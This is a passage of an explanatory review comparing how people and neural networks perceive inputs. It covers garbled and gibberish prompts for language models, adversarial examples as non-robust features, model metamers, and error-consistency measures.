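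The search may add hints about how the words fit together. Duan and colleagues found that a model's internal representation of the garbled text moved closer to that of the natural text once the model processed the question. The question probably supplies some of the missing structure.

They also trained models on 1,000 pairs of garbled instructions and readable answers. In head-to-head comparisons, these models won 49.7% of the time against models trained with readable instructions. However, the models may have learned much of what they did from the answers. On a broader set of tests, Llama-3-8B scored 0.547 after training with garbled instructions and 0.516 after training with empty ones. The gap was larger for Llama-3-70B, which scored 0.748 and 0.631, respectively.

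It takes an experiment to find out whether people can read such text, as the dispute over images showed. In *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) had models compress ten long passages without regard for human readers, then asked university students and Gemini 3.1 Pro three questions about each. The students' accuracy fell on the compressed versions, while Gemini's stayed high.

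However, the compressed text mixes several languages with symbols and emojis, so the students may have lacked some of the vocabulary. Models also differ in how well they read and write it. In a larger test, Gemini answered 97.2% of questions correctly from the original passages, 93.5% from GPT-5.4's compressed versions and 77.1% from those of the Chinese model Kimi.

### Irrelevant and gibberish instructions

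A readable prompt can raise a model's accuracy even when it has nothing to do with the task. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write instructions about tone, ritual or persona, rejected any that contained words related to the task, and kept the ones that raised accuracy most. With the best of these, Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73.2% on seven benchmarks, compared with 68.0% with prompts from a method that optimises relevant instructions and 60.1% with the best general-purpose prompt. The three smaller models showed no such advantage over the best alternative.

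The researchers then replaced most of the text with meaningless strings of letters, digits and punctuation. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Qwen3.5-27B scored 55.2% with gibberish, 54.4% with coherent but irrelevant prompts and 41.1% with the best general-purpose prompt. The percentages imply a test of about 90 questions, so the first two scores are effectively equal.

The gibberish prompts still contained a little English that told the model how to format its answer. This may explain part of their effect, and testing the formatting instruction alone would show how much. The search also chose each prompt for its effect on one model and benchmark. Prompts found for one model generally did poorly on others, so they seem to exploit quirks of a particular model. Many of the evil twins, which keep some of the original words, also work on other models.

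Gibberish was less effective at producing a specific behaviour. Batorski and colleagues searched for prompts that would make Qwen3.5-27B always choose the first option. With coherent text about being first, the model chose it 99.7% of the time, but with gibberish it did so only 56.7% of the time.

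## Predictive patterns that people cannot see

Fooling images look strange to people, but most adversarial examples look like ordinary photographs. A computer makes one by changing a real input slightly, in a way calculated to make a network answer wrongly. Adversarial examples matter for security, and they also show that a network's answer depends on something in the pixels that people don't notice. This may be a quirk of one network or a pattern that predicts the class in new photographs.

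### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that networks learn many such predictive patterns. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have an average of zero and a variance of one. If the label y is either −1 or +1, a feature is useful when

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ above 0

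where E is the average over the data. It is robustly useful when the average stays above zero under the worst allowed change δ to each input:

E[minimum over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ above 0

A useful feature that fails this stricter test is non-robust.

Suppose a measurement of body shape averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class, and a measurement of a faint pattern averages +0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Shape alone identifies the animal 84% of the time, and the faint pattern alone does so 98% of the time. After scaling, the usefulness of shape is 0.71 and that of the faint pattern is 0.89. If an adversary can shift each measurement by 0.2, the usefulness of shape falls only to 0.57, but the faint pattern's falls to −0.89, so the pattern now points to the wrong animal. Ordinary training still favours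 the faint pattern, because the loss doesn't depend on how easily someone could reverse the pattern.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, objects that this definition is too broad, because for every robust feature one can construct a non-robust feature that agrees with it on all the data. The definition therefore can't establish that photographs contain predictive patterns people overlook, so the experiments matter more.

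### Training on images that look mislabelled

The main experiment has four steps:

1. Train a network on ordinary labelled photographs.
2. Choose a target class for each photograph and change the pixels slightly until the network assigns the photograph to that class.
3. Label the altered photograph with the target class. A picture that people see as a cat may now have the label "deer".
4. Train a new network on the altered photographs and test it on ordinary ones with their correct labels.

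On CIFAR-10, the limit on the total change is equivalent to shifting every colour value by about 2 levels on a scale of 0 to 255. Ilyas and colleagues chose the targets either at random or by a fixed rule that moved each class to the next one in the list. They also used a version of ImageNet restricted to nine broad animal classes.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
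| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

With random targets, the visible animal or object is almost unrelated to the label, so a network that learned only from what people see should score about 10% on CIFAR-10. With fixed targets, it should do even worse, because every visible cat in the training set is labeled "deer" and the network would learn to label ordinary cats as deer. The new network could succeed only by learning the patterns the alterations added, and those patterns must also occur in ordinary photographs of the target class. An arbitrary code hidden in the training images wouldn't help, because the test photographs wouldn't contain it.

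The new networks also scored 55% (random targets) and 44% (fixed targets) on a separately collected set of similar photographs, so the result doesn't depend on peculiarities of the original test set.

As a control, the researchers calculated the changes with a network that had gone through adversarial training, which applies the worst allowed change to each training image before the network learns from it. Small changes can't easily reverse the features such a network uses. With fixed targets, the new network trained on the altered images gave the correct label to only 5.8% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs and the next label in the list to 65.5%. It had learned from the visible objects, as expected if the alterations contained no strongly predictive pattern.

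With random targets, however, the same control scored 25.2%, well above chance, possibly because the changes added faint traces of visible cues. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimates that robust features can account for at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points in one random-target result. The fixed-target result is better evidence because the visible object points to the wrong answer and is a much stronger cue than any faint trace.

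### Keeping only the robust features

In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from the data. For each CIFAR-10 photograph, they took another photograph at random and adjusted its pixels until it produced nearly the same activity as the original in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. They gave the adjusted image the original's label, then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way. For comparison, they also rebuilt the images using a standard network.

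| Training | Ordinary test images | Small adversarial changes | Changes twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Standard, images rebuilt with robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Standard, images rebuilt with standard network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the data made the new network much more robust, which suggests that networks' usual fragility comes partly from patterns in the photographs. But the new network was still far less robust than the adversarially trained one.

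Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment and found a larger gap. When each colour value could change by up to 8 levels out of 255, accuracy was 61.6% for the adversarially trained network and 2.0% for the one trained on the rebuilt images. They then rebuilt the images again using the new network's features, and the results looked more like those from a standard network. The new network had apparently found non-robust features in images meant to exclude them. A robust feature can be a combination of several non-robust ones, so a dataset that preserves it may preserve them too.

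### Adversarial changes without a useful pattern

Nakkiran showed that adversarial examples can also exploit quirks of a single network. The standard method changes an image step by step to raise the network's confidence in the target class. Nakkiran's version also keeps ten other networks, trained from different starting points, confident in the correct class. This discourages changes that add patterns the networks share.

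The table compares the two methods on CIFAR-10 with fixed targets. "Transfer" is how often a change also makes a newly trained network choose the target class. The last two columns show how a network trained on the altered images classifies ordinary photographs.

| Limit on change | Method | Transfer | Correct label | Next label in list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per colour value | Standard | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
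| Per colour value | Nakkiran's | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Total | Standard | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Total | Nakkiran's | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's changes fooled the network they targeted at least 98.6% of the time, yet a new network learned almost nothing useful from them. This is also evidence that the new network in the relabelling experiment did not succeed just by imitating the original network's answers. Every label in that experiment was the original network's answer to the altered image, but so were nearly all the labels in Nakkiran's version, where the new network failed.

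The standard method's results depend on how it limits the changes. With a limit on each colour value, the new network followed the visible object more often than the added pattern. In the original experiment, which allowed a smaller total change and took more steps, the network followed the added pattern 43.7% of the time and the visible object 16.2%. The experiment therefore shows that invisible patterns can be sufficient for prediction, but it doesn't measure how much an ordinary network relies on them when the visible evidence points to the same answer.

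A network can become fragile even when the data contain no non-robust pattern. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 nearly black or nearly white images, a tenth of which had the wrong label. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple rule could withstand changes of up to 0.9. The network learned a robust rule after one pass through the data, but after it had memorised the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 could reverse almost every answer.

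In a reply published with Nakkiran's article, Ilyas and colleagues accept that some adversarial examples are bugs. They maintain that non-robust features also contribute to networks' fragility, so fixing the bugs wouldn't eliminate it. The two results are compatible, but they mean that a single adversarial example is weak evidence of a predictive pattern. The evidence is stronger if the same change affects other networks, or if a network trained on images with such changes can classify ordinary images.

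### Later tests and a rival explanation

Crawford and colleagues estimate how many adversarial examples exploit quirks of one network and how many involve features that networks share. They score how four copies of a network, trained from different starting points, respond to the change in an image. A score near 0 means the copies hardly react, and a score of 1 means they react as if the image had been replaced by an ordinary photograph of the target class. With changes of at most 1 level out of 255 per colour value, 64% of the successful adversarial examples for a standard CIFAR-10 network scored below 0.1. The share was 40% at 3 levels and 0.2% at 8. So the smallest successful changes mostly exploit quirks of one network, while larger ones mostly involve features that the copies share.

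About 95% of ordinary adversarial examples kept the target label after the mild crops, rotations and colour shifts used in training, compared with only 4% of those designed not to affect other networks. Of the latter group, 86% returned to the correct label. The score is still an indirect measure, because copies with the same architecture might share a flaw, and a real pattern that only one copy had learned would look like a bug.

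*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) gives more weight to how networks store features. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has units by letting their representations overlap, so activating one feature slightly activates others. This usually does little harm because few features are active at once, but an adversary can slightly activate many features together so that their small effects add up.

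They tested this on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 units. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition. The evidence from ResNet-18 is less direct. Sparse autoencoders, which try to separate overlapping features, reconstructed the internal activity of robust versions more accurately, as one would expect if those versions had less superposition. But the researchers could not change superposition in ResNet-18 to see whether its robustness changed.

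Gorton and Lewis suggest that the relabelling experiment works because adversarial changes contain mixtures of useful features. If so, these changes may look like noise because of how the network stores features, rather than because photographs contain a separate class of invisible patterns. Their experiments don't test this explanation of the relabelling result.

Non-robust features may be useful only for certain kinds of training. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reports that they work well when a network learns from labels but poorly when it learns from images alone. On a combined measure of usefulness across training methods, they scored 0.307, compared with 0.791 for robust features. This suggests that the patterns are closer to shortcuts than to general descriptions of what an image shows. The finding is compatible with the relabelling experiment, which concerns learning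 from labels.

Researchers still use the distinction. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026), for instance, assumes that the hardest-to-learn training examples contain only non-robust and memorised features. Consistent with this assumption, mislabelling those examples had little effect on the robustness of an adversarially trained network.

### Medical images

*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) repeated the random-target experiment on five collections of small medical images. A network trained on the altered images reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) of 59.2% on tissue slides, where chance is 11%, and 81.6% on detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, where chance is 50%. Because the targets were random, faint visible cues may account for part of these scores, as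 they did in the original experiment.

The researchers then compared standard networks with adversarially trained ones, which rely more on robust features. They tested both on the original images and on versions with blur, noise, altered contrast and other distortions. The table shows the results for the tissue slides and for scans of the retina.

| Images | Training | Original | Distorted |
|---|---|---|---|
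| Tissue slides | Standard | 88.6% | 24.9% |
| Tissue slides | Adversarial | 76.1% | 45.8% |
| Retinal scans | Standard | 82.9% | 27.7% |
| Retinal scans | Adversarial | 72.6% | 60.9% |

Adversarial training reduced accuracy on the original images in all five collections but raised it on distorted images in all but the chest X-rays. Non-robust features therefore seem to help under familiar conditions but become unreliable when image quality changes. However, adversarial training also exposes a network to altered images, which could itself help the network handle noise and blur. Scans from a new hospital would be a more realistic test than artificial distortions.

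### Are people blind to these patterns?

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that people may miss non-robust features because their eyesight isn't sharp enough, or because they can't take in fine detail spread across a whole image. Several experiments have since tested whether people respond to adversarial changes, and an earlier one had found signs that they do.

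*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which 38 people saw photographs for about a fifteenth of a second, followed by noise patterns, and chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The researchers had altered the photographs to make ten networks choose the wrong class. The alterations changed pixel values by up to 32 levels out of 255, which was visible but didn't generally mislead people who had unlimited time.

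As a control, the researchers turned the pattern of changes upside down before adding it to the photograph. Participants each worked on one or more of three pairs of classes, which gave 91 combinations of participant and pair. In 61 of these, accuracy was lower with the upright pattern than with the inverted one. The upright pattern might have lowered accuracy by hiding important parts of the object, so the researchers ran another test in which neither answer was correct. For example, people had to call an aeroplane a cat or a dog after the image had been altered towards one of them. For all three pairs, they chose the targeted class more often than chance, which hiding parts of the image can't explain.

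Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, used smaller changes of 2 to 16 levels and gave people unlimited time. In one experiment, participants saw two versions of the same photograph, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and chose the one that looked more like a cat or, in other trials, more like a truck. A general preference for the sharper or less distorted version couldn't explain choices that matched the networks' on both questions.

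Even when the changes were only 2 levels, people chose the version altered towards the named class in 52% of trials, slightly more often than the 50% expected from guessing. A network that was not used to make the changes chose that version in 85.3% of trials. The experiment's design made the effect on people easier to detect, because the object in the photograph did not help them choose. People are therefore slightly sensitive to these changes, but the changes have little influence on what they normally see. The researchers designed the changes to fool several networks at once, which may have favoured patterns that people can detect.

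### Changes made with robust networks

Image changes calculated with adversarially trained networks affect people far more than those calculated with standard networks. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed people altered photographs for a fifth of a second and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal. At the largest change in the main experiments, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original animal. When the researchers designed the changes to make people see a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Changes of the same size had almost no effect when the researchers calculated them with a standard network or blended in a real photograph of the target animal.

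The change was equivalent to shifting every colour value by about 20 levels out of 255, ten times the limit in the relabelling experiment on similar photographs. A dog photograph with the visible features of a bird may no longer be a clear picture of a dog, so "bird" isn't necessarily a mistake. The experiment shows that a robust network's features are much closer to human ones, not that people are sensitive to a standard network's non-robust features. The match is incomplete, since people typically needed a change about twice as large as a second robust network did for the same disruption.

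Robust networks can also help people learn to recognise unfamiliar categories. *L-WISE* (2024) describes a method that uses such a network to choose easier training images and enhance them, then gradually increases the difficulty and reduces the enhancement. Learners trained this way classified unaltered test images more accurately and finished training sooner. The method combined selection with enhancement, so the result doesn't show how much the enhancement contributed. But because the test images were unaltered, whatever the learners picked up must also be visible in ordinary images.

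## Differences people notice and networks ignore

Recognising anything requires some invariance, meaning that a response stays the same when the input changes. For example, a classifier should give the same answer when a cat turns its head. Invariance is excessive when it extends to changes that matter, such as one that turns a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog. Adversarial examples exploit the opposite fault, in which a network responds to a change that people can't see.

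### Scores from one picture, appearance from another

Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) demonstrated excessive invariance with an invertible network, which can run backwards from its output to the exact image that produced it. The output contains the class scores, which determine the network's answer, and many other numbers that don't affect it. The researchers combined the class scores of one image with the other numbers from a second image and ran the network backwards. To people, the resulting image looked like the second one, but the network gave it the same answer as the first, with the same confidence.

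Jacobsen and colleagues argue that the cross-entropy loss causes this problem because it rewards class scores that contain enough information to identify the label, even if they leave out other relevant information in the image. Suppose the 3s and 8s in a training set differ both in shape and in the amount of ink. A network that uses only the ink and is right with 99% confidence has a loss of 0.01, so learning the shape as well can lower the loss by at most that much. But the network will mistake a thinly drawn 8 for a 3. Jacobsen and colleagues added a term to the loss that penalises any information about the class in the network's other outputs, which pushes that information into the class scores. In their experiments, this gave some control over the problem.

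### Digits that change while the answer stays the same

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for small changes to MNIST digits that people notice and networks ignore. For each of 100 digits, they found the most similar training image of a different digit, allowing for slight shifts and rotations, and copied over some of the pixels that differed. In one case, changing 20 of the 784 pixels turned a 3 into a 5. Forty people labelled the altered images. For 55 of the 100 images, at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit.

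On the images where people's answer had changed, a standard network gave the new label 80% of the time, compared with 56% and 27% for two adversarially trained networks. Another method, which could alter every pixel by up to 40% of the brightness range, changed people's answer for 37 images. The standard network agreed with the new label on 51% of these, and the two adversarially trained networks agreed on 16% and 19%.

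A network that disagrees with people may have picked a third digit instead of keeping its original answer, so these figures don't measure invariance alone. The result is clearer for a network whose designers had proved that it would still give at least 87% of the test images their original labels after any change of up to 40% per pixel. On the 100 images altered within that limit, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On 50 images that one of the researchers had altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is valid, but it covers some changes that turn one digit into another.

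The size of a change in pixels is a poor measure of how much the change matters to people. Tramèr and colleagues show two altered versions of a goldfinch photograph, one with a pineapple in place of the bird and one with faint random noise added. By one common measure, the two changes are the same size. Training a network to ignore all changes of that size would also teach it to ignore the pineapple.

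A simple model helps explain how such a network can still do well on an i.i.d. test. Each example has two measurements. The first is +0.5 or −0.5 and defines the class. The second is +1 or −1 and is almost unrelated to the class in general, but agrees with it in nearly all of a tidied-up dataset. If the network is trained to give the same answer after any change of up to 0.99 in each measurement, it can't rely on the first, because such a change can reverse its sign. It can rely on the second, which still predicts the class in test examples from the same dataset. The number of bright pixels in an MNIST image is like the second measurement, because it helps identify 8s in that dataset but probably wouldn't help much elsewhere.

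Adding small rotations and shifts during training made the robust networks agree with people more often, but those trained to withstand large changes still agreed with people less often than a standard network did.

### Making a model metamer

The digit experiment starts with a particular change, from one digit to another, and checks whether a network responds. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, developed a test that doesn't require a guess about what a network ignores. A model metamer is a synthetic input that produces nearly the same activations at some stage of a network as a natural input does. The procedure for images has four steps:

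1. Run the network on a photograph and record all the activations, A, at one stage.
2. Start from random noise and adjust its pixels, keeping the network's weights fixed, to reduce ‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖, where A′ stands for the activations that the new image produces. The researchers made 24,000 adjustments per image.
3. Check the match. On three measures of similarity, it has to be closer than chance, judged against 1,000,000 random pairs of training images. The network also has to put both images in the same class.
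4. Ask people to classify the new image.

In these networks, information flows only forwards, so two images that produce the same response at one stage also do so at every later stage, including the final answer. Earlier stages can still respond differently to the two images. The first stages discard little information, so their metamers look much like the original photograph. Later stages discard more, possibly including information that people would consider relevant.

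People saw each image for 0.3 seconds, then a noise pattern, and picked one of 16 categories. The researchers tested ten standard image networks, five of them trained on especially large datasets. For every network, people's accuracy fell as the matched stage got later, and was close to chance (6%) at the last stages. Many of these late-stage metamers looked like noise.

The researchers also tested two networks that recognise spoken words. People heard two-second clips and typed the word in the middle, choosing from 793 possibilities. In an earlier laboratory study, people had identified about 86% of natural clips. In the new test, accuracy again fell sharply for metamers from the networks' late stages, which sounded like noise.

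Networks that learned from images without labels gave similar results, so training on category names isn't the cause. Texture bias isn't the cause either, because training on repainted photographs increases a network's shape bias but didn't make its metamers easier for people to recognise. The method doesn't need a classifier. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) applies it to networks that process graphs, which are sets of linked points.

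Metamers made for a network's late stages resemble the static-like fooling images but meet a stricter condition, since they have to reproduce a whole stage's response to one particular photograph. Making metamers for each stage in turn shows roughly where in the network the mismatch with people arises.

### Colour metamers and model metamers

The term "metamers" comes from research on colour vision, where it refers to lights that look identical despite having different mixtures of wavelengths. Metamers helped to show that human colour vision depends on three types of sensor. If two lights produce the same response in all three, later stages of the visual system cannot tell them apart.

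In the classical test of a model, people say whether they can see a difference between two stimuli that the model treats as the same, called metamers. Feather and colleagues only ask whether people put both in the same category, because they consider the classical test too strict for a network trained on a single task. A network that names objects doesn't need to retain the exact position of every whisker, but people would notice if the whiskers moved. A model that fails the easier test still shows a mismatch with people, because people who can't recognise a metamer could tell it from the original.

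Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient for a network to have human-like invariances. A program that copied its input would pass, because its only metamer for a photograph would be the photograph itself, yet it couldn't recognise anything. Failing shows that a network's features can't fully account for how people recognise things, but the brain may still use some of those features. For example, people use sound statistics averaged over time, although metamers that preserve only such statistics don't sound like recognisable speech.

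### What adversarial training changes

Adversarial training made the metamers of image networks easier for people to recognise in every version that Feather and colleagues tried. Training with random changes of the same size didn't have this effect. Metamers from late layers were still harder to recognise than natural images, and having only 16 categories to choose from makes even badly distorted images easier to classify. For the speech networks, adversarial changes to an internal, ear-like representation of the sound helped more than adversarial changes to the sound wave.

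More robust networks didn't reliably have more recognisable metamers. Across 26 image networks, robustness and recognisability had a correlation of 0.73, but this mostly reflected the gap between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet were about equally robust, but one had much more recognisable metamers. That version smoothed its signals before reducing their resolution, which prevents fine detail from turning into false coarse patterns.

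A network can be robust without having recognisable metamers, or have recognisable metamers without being robust. It is robust if it gives the same answer to all the images that people can't tell from the original. Its metamers are the images that produce the same activations as the original, and they are recognisable if people give the same answer to all of them as to the original.

The same distinction helps reconcile these results with those on digits, where adversarial training increased invariance. Tramèr and colleagues point out that training a network to withstand changes that matter to people necessarily makes its final answer too invariant, but not necessarily its earlier layers. They also expected the problem to be less visible in photographs, because nobody had yet trained a network to withstand large changes to them.

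### Recognition by other networks

If late metamers contained evidence that people miss but networks generally use, other networks should recognise them. Feather and colleagues tested this by running each network's metamers through the other networks. These generally failed to recognise late metamers from a standard ResNet-50. They did better on metamers from adversarially trained networks, as people did. Across networks and stages, how well other networks recognised a set of metamers strongly predicted how well people recognised it.

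Much of the mismatch therefore comes from invariances peculiar to individual networks. People may have peculiar invariances too, but the same method can't test for them in people because it requires access to all of a system's internal responses. Feather and colleagues argue that a recognition system doesn't need such invariances, because changes to training and architecture greatly reduced them in the networks.

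The mismatch is easy to miss with other tests. The first five image networks tested included three that, when the experiments began, ranked first, second and fourth on a benchmark for predicting activity in the visual system. Across a larger set of networks, scores for predicting brain activity had no statistically significant relationship with how recognisable the metamers were.

### One image for several networks

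In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) adjusted a single image to match the responses of several networks. They made 40,000 adjustments, switching to the next network after every ten. An image that matches all the networks' responses can't rely on a peculiarity of just one, so it should preserve more of what the networks have in common.

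On average, other networks recognised 42% of the metamers from late stages, compared with less than 20% in most earlier experiments. Groups of convolutional networks, with or without adversarial training, produced recognisable metamers at late stages, but groups of standard transformers didn't. Metamers from adversarially trained transformers looked natural, but other networks often failed to recognise them.

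The researchers tested no human participants, so their evidence that people could recognise these images consists of their own impressions, published examples and automatic measures of image quality. The late stage was also 80% of the way through each network, but people's accuracy in the original study was lowest at the very end.

Even if people could recognise every ensemble metamer, the original result would stand. An image that matched four networks would be a metamer of each, and would show only that each network has some recognisable metamers. A network passes the original test only if people can recognise all its metamers, so one clear counterexample is enough for it to fail. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that their search may find some kinds of metamer more often than others. This can't explain why unrecognisable metamers exist, but it could distort comparisons of how badly different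 networks fail.

Favouring smooth images during the search also made AlexNet's metamers easier to recognise, but less so than adversarial training did. A search that favours natural-looking images can also hide a mismatch, because it avoids the strange images that the network accepts.

In *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of how far networks share invariances. They used 80 image networks from 15 architectural families to predict brain activity in two visual areas, then made metamers that preserved the predictions of one whole family. An error of 0 means the predicted responses to the metamer and the original are the same, and 1 means they differ as much as responses to unrelated images. The average error was 0.09 for the family used to make the metamer and 0.41 for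 the others. Different families therefore share some of their invariances, though this study didn't test whether people could recognise the images either.

### Stretch-and-Squeeze

In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) search for the most extreme changes that a network tolerates. Their method, Stretch-and-Squeeze, makes a new image as different as possible from a reference image while keeping the score for one class, such as "cup", close to its value for the reference. It measures the difference at a stage before that score, which can be the pixels, a middle layer or a deep layer. An image generator trained on natural pictures produces the candidates, and an evolutionary search selects among them, so the method doesn't need gradients.

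Maximising the difference in pixels mainly changed brightness and contrast. Maximising it in a middle layer mainly changed texture and colour, and maximising it in a deep layer tended to change the viewpoint or the number of objects.

Twenty-five people saw images from a standard and an adversarially trained ResNet-50, based on the pixels, a middle layer or a deep layer. They saw each image for a twentieth of a second and chose among 12 categories. They recognised images from the adversarially trained network more often overall, but their accuracy on these images fell with depth. For the standard network, images based on the deep layer were the easiest to recognise, so the gap between the two networks narrowed at that layer.

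This need not contradict the metamer results, where later stages of standard networks gave less recognisable images, because "late" refers to different things in the two methods. A late metamer keeps the activations of a late stage fixed and lets everything before it vary. Stretch-and-Squeeze fixes only one output score and maximises the change at the chosen stage. Its pixel version changes the image itself as much as possible while preserving that score. This makes it closer to a metamer of the final stage, and people also found the images it produced for the standard network hard to recognise.

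The generator also affects what people see. Tausani and colleagues note that the images from the standard network lacked the fine patterns that usually appear when researchers optimise images for such networks, which suggests that the generator pulled the search towards natural pictures. The invariance is approximate. In one experiment with the adversarially trained network, the score the search tried to preserve fell by 34% on average. Preserving one class's score doesn't guarantee that the network gives the same answer, because another class's score can rise above it.

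The decline with depth may not occur with all types of adversarial training. The network above was trained to withstand changes limited in total size. When the researchers used a network trained with a limit on the change to each colour value instead, other networks recognised the images from its deeper stages at least as well as those from its earlier stages. The researchers didn't repeat that test with people.

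### Changing an image until people notice

All these methods start from what a network ignores and then test what people see. *MAME* (Kamao, Ono and colleagues, 2026) instead measures directly what people fail to notice. In its method, multidimensional adaptive metamer exploration, a participant sees a reference image and an altered version, then sees one of them again and says which it was. The computer uses the answers to adjust the size of the next change, and so finds the point at which the participant begins to see a difference.

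An image can change in too many ways to try them all, so the researchers use an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to choose which changes to show people. At an early, a middle and a late layer, they calculate the correlations between features across the whole image, much as style transfer does to capture texture. They then pick three independent patterns of variation per layer and alter the image along each. People's answers determine how large a change must be to count.

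People were less sensitive to changes based on the early layer than to those based on the late one. Kamao and colleagues conclude that the network matches human vision less well at the early stage, although people recognise early metamers best. Both findings can hold because an early layer discards little. An image that matches it therefore looks like the original, but the layer also registers differences that people overlook, so the network is too sensitive here rather than too invariant.

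To compare changes in early and late features, the researchers scaled each pattern by how much it varies across 1,000 photographs. Another scale could rank the layers differently. The method also can't detect human blind spots in directions the network doesn't supply.

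## Comparing human and model errors item by item

Two classifiers that each get 80 out of 100 photographs right may have no mistakes in common. One may fail on dark photographs and the other on photographs with unusual backgrounds. Equal accuracy is therefore weak evidence that they follow the same rule. Researchers learn more by comparing the classifiers' answers image by image, which, unlike making metamers, requires no access to a network's internal activity. They also compare which parts of an image people and networks use, and which images they treat as similar.

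### Counting shared errors

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure called error consistency, written κ. It compares how often two observers are both right or both wrong (c_obs) with how often this would happen if their errors were independent (c_exp). If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂,

c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Two observers who are each 80% accurate would by chance both be right on 64% of items and both be wrong on 4%, so they would agree on 68%. If they actually agree on 74%, κ is (0.74 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.19. They then both get seven items in 100 wrong, compared with the four expected by chance. A κ of 1 means that they fail on exactly the same items, and a negative κ means that they share fewer errors than expected by chance.

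*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple interpretation of κ for two observers with equal accuracy. If one observer copies the other's result, right or wrong, on some fraction of the items and responds independently on the rest, κ equals the copied fraction, which is 19% in the example above.

A high κ doesn't prove that two observers use the same cue, because different cues can fail on the same items. For example, if half of the photographs are blurred, an observer that uses only outlines and another that uses only texture might both get every sharp photograph right and half of the blurred ones, with independent errors. Each would have 75% accuracy, they would agree on 75% of the photographs, and κ would be 0.33. κ also ignores which wrong answer each observer gives, so if one calls a cat a dog and the other calls it a lorry, that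 counts as agreement.

A low κ is better evidence that two rules differ, though it doesn't identify the cue responsible. Random slips can also lower κ, since two people who use the same cues but lose concentration at different moments will make different mistakes. The κ between pairs of people is a useful baseline because such slips lower it too.

### Networks resemble one another more than they resemble people

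In the 2020 study, Geirhos and colleagues reanalysed the earlier experiment on pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture, counting an answer as correct if it matched the shape. The average κ between two people was 0.331. Between people and networks, it was 0.068 for ResNet-50, 0.080 for the much older AlexNet and 0.066 for CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system. But κ between CORnet-S and ResNet-50 was 0.711. The highest κ for any pair of networks was 0.793, between a 121-layer network and an 18-layer network from a different family, both tested on line drawings.

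The gap between κ values of 0.331 and 0.068 overstates how much people and ResNet-50 differed in which pictures they got wrong. Two observers with accuracies p₁ and p₂ can agree, by both being right or both being wrong, on at most 1 − |p₁ − p₂| of the items. People matched the shape in about 78% of the pictures and ResNet-50 in 18%, so they could agree on at most about 40%, and chance would produce 32%. The highest possible κ was therefore about 0.12, and the observed 0.068 is more than half of that. ResNet-50's low accuracy is still evidence that it used a different rule, since it mostly did not follow shape, but this can be seen without comparing errors item by item.

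Networks trained partly on repainted photographs had a stronger shape bias, and κ with people rose to 0.195 for the most shape-biased one. This rise is harder to interpret because these networks also gave more answers that counted as right, which raised the maximum κ.

The comparison between CORnet-S and ResNet-50 doesn't have this problem, because both networks were 18% accurate. Their shared errors are good evidence that CORnet-S's brain-inspired design hardly changed which pictures it got wrong.

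### What larger training sets changed

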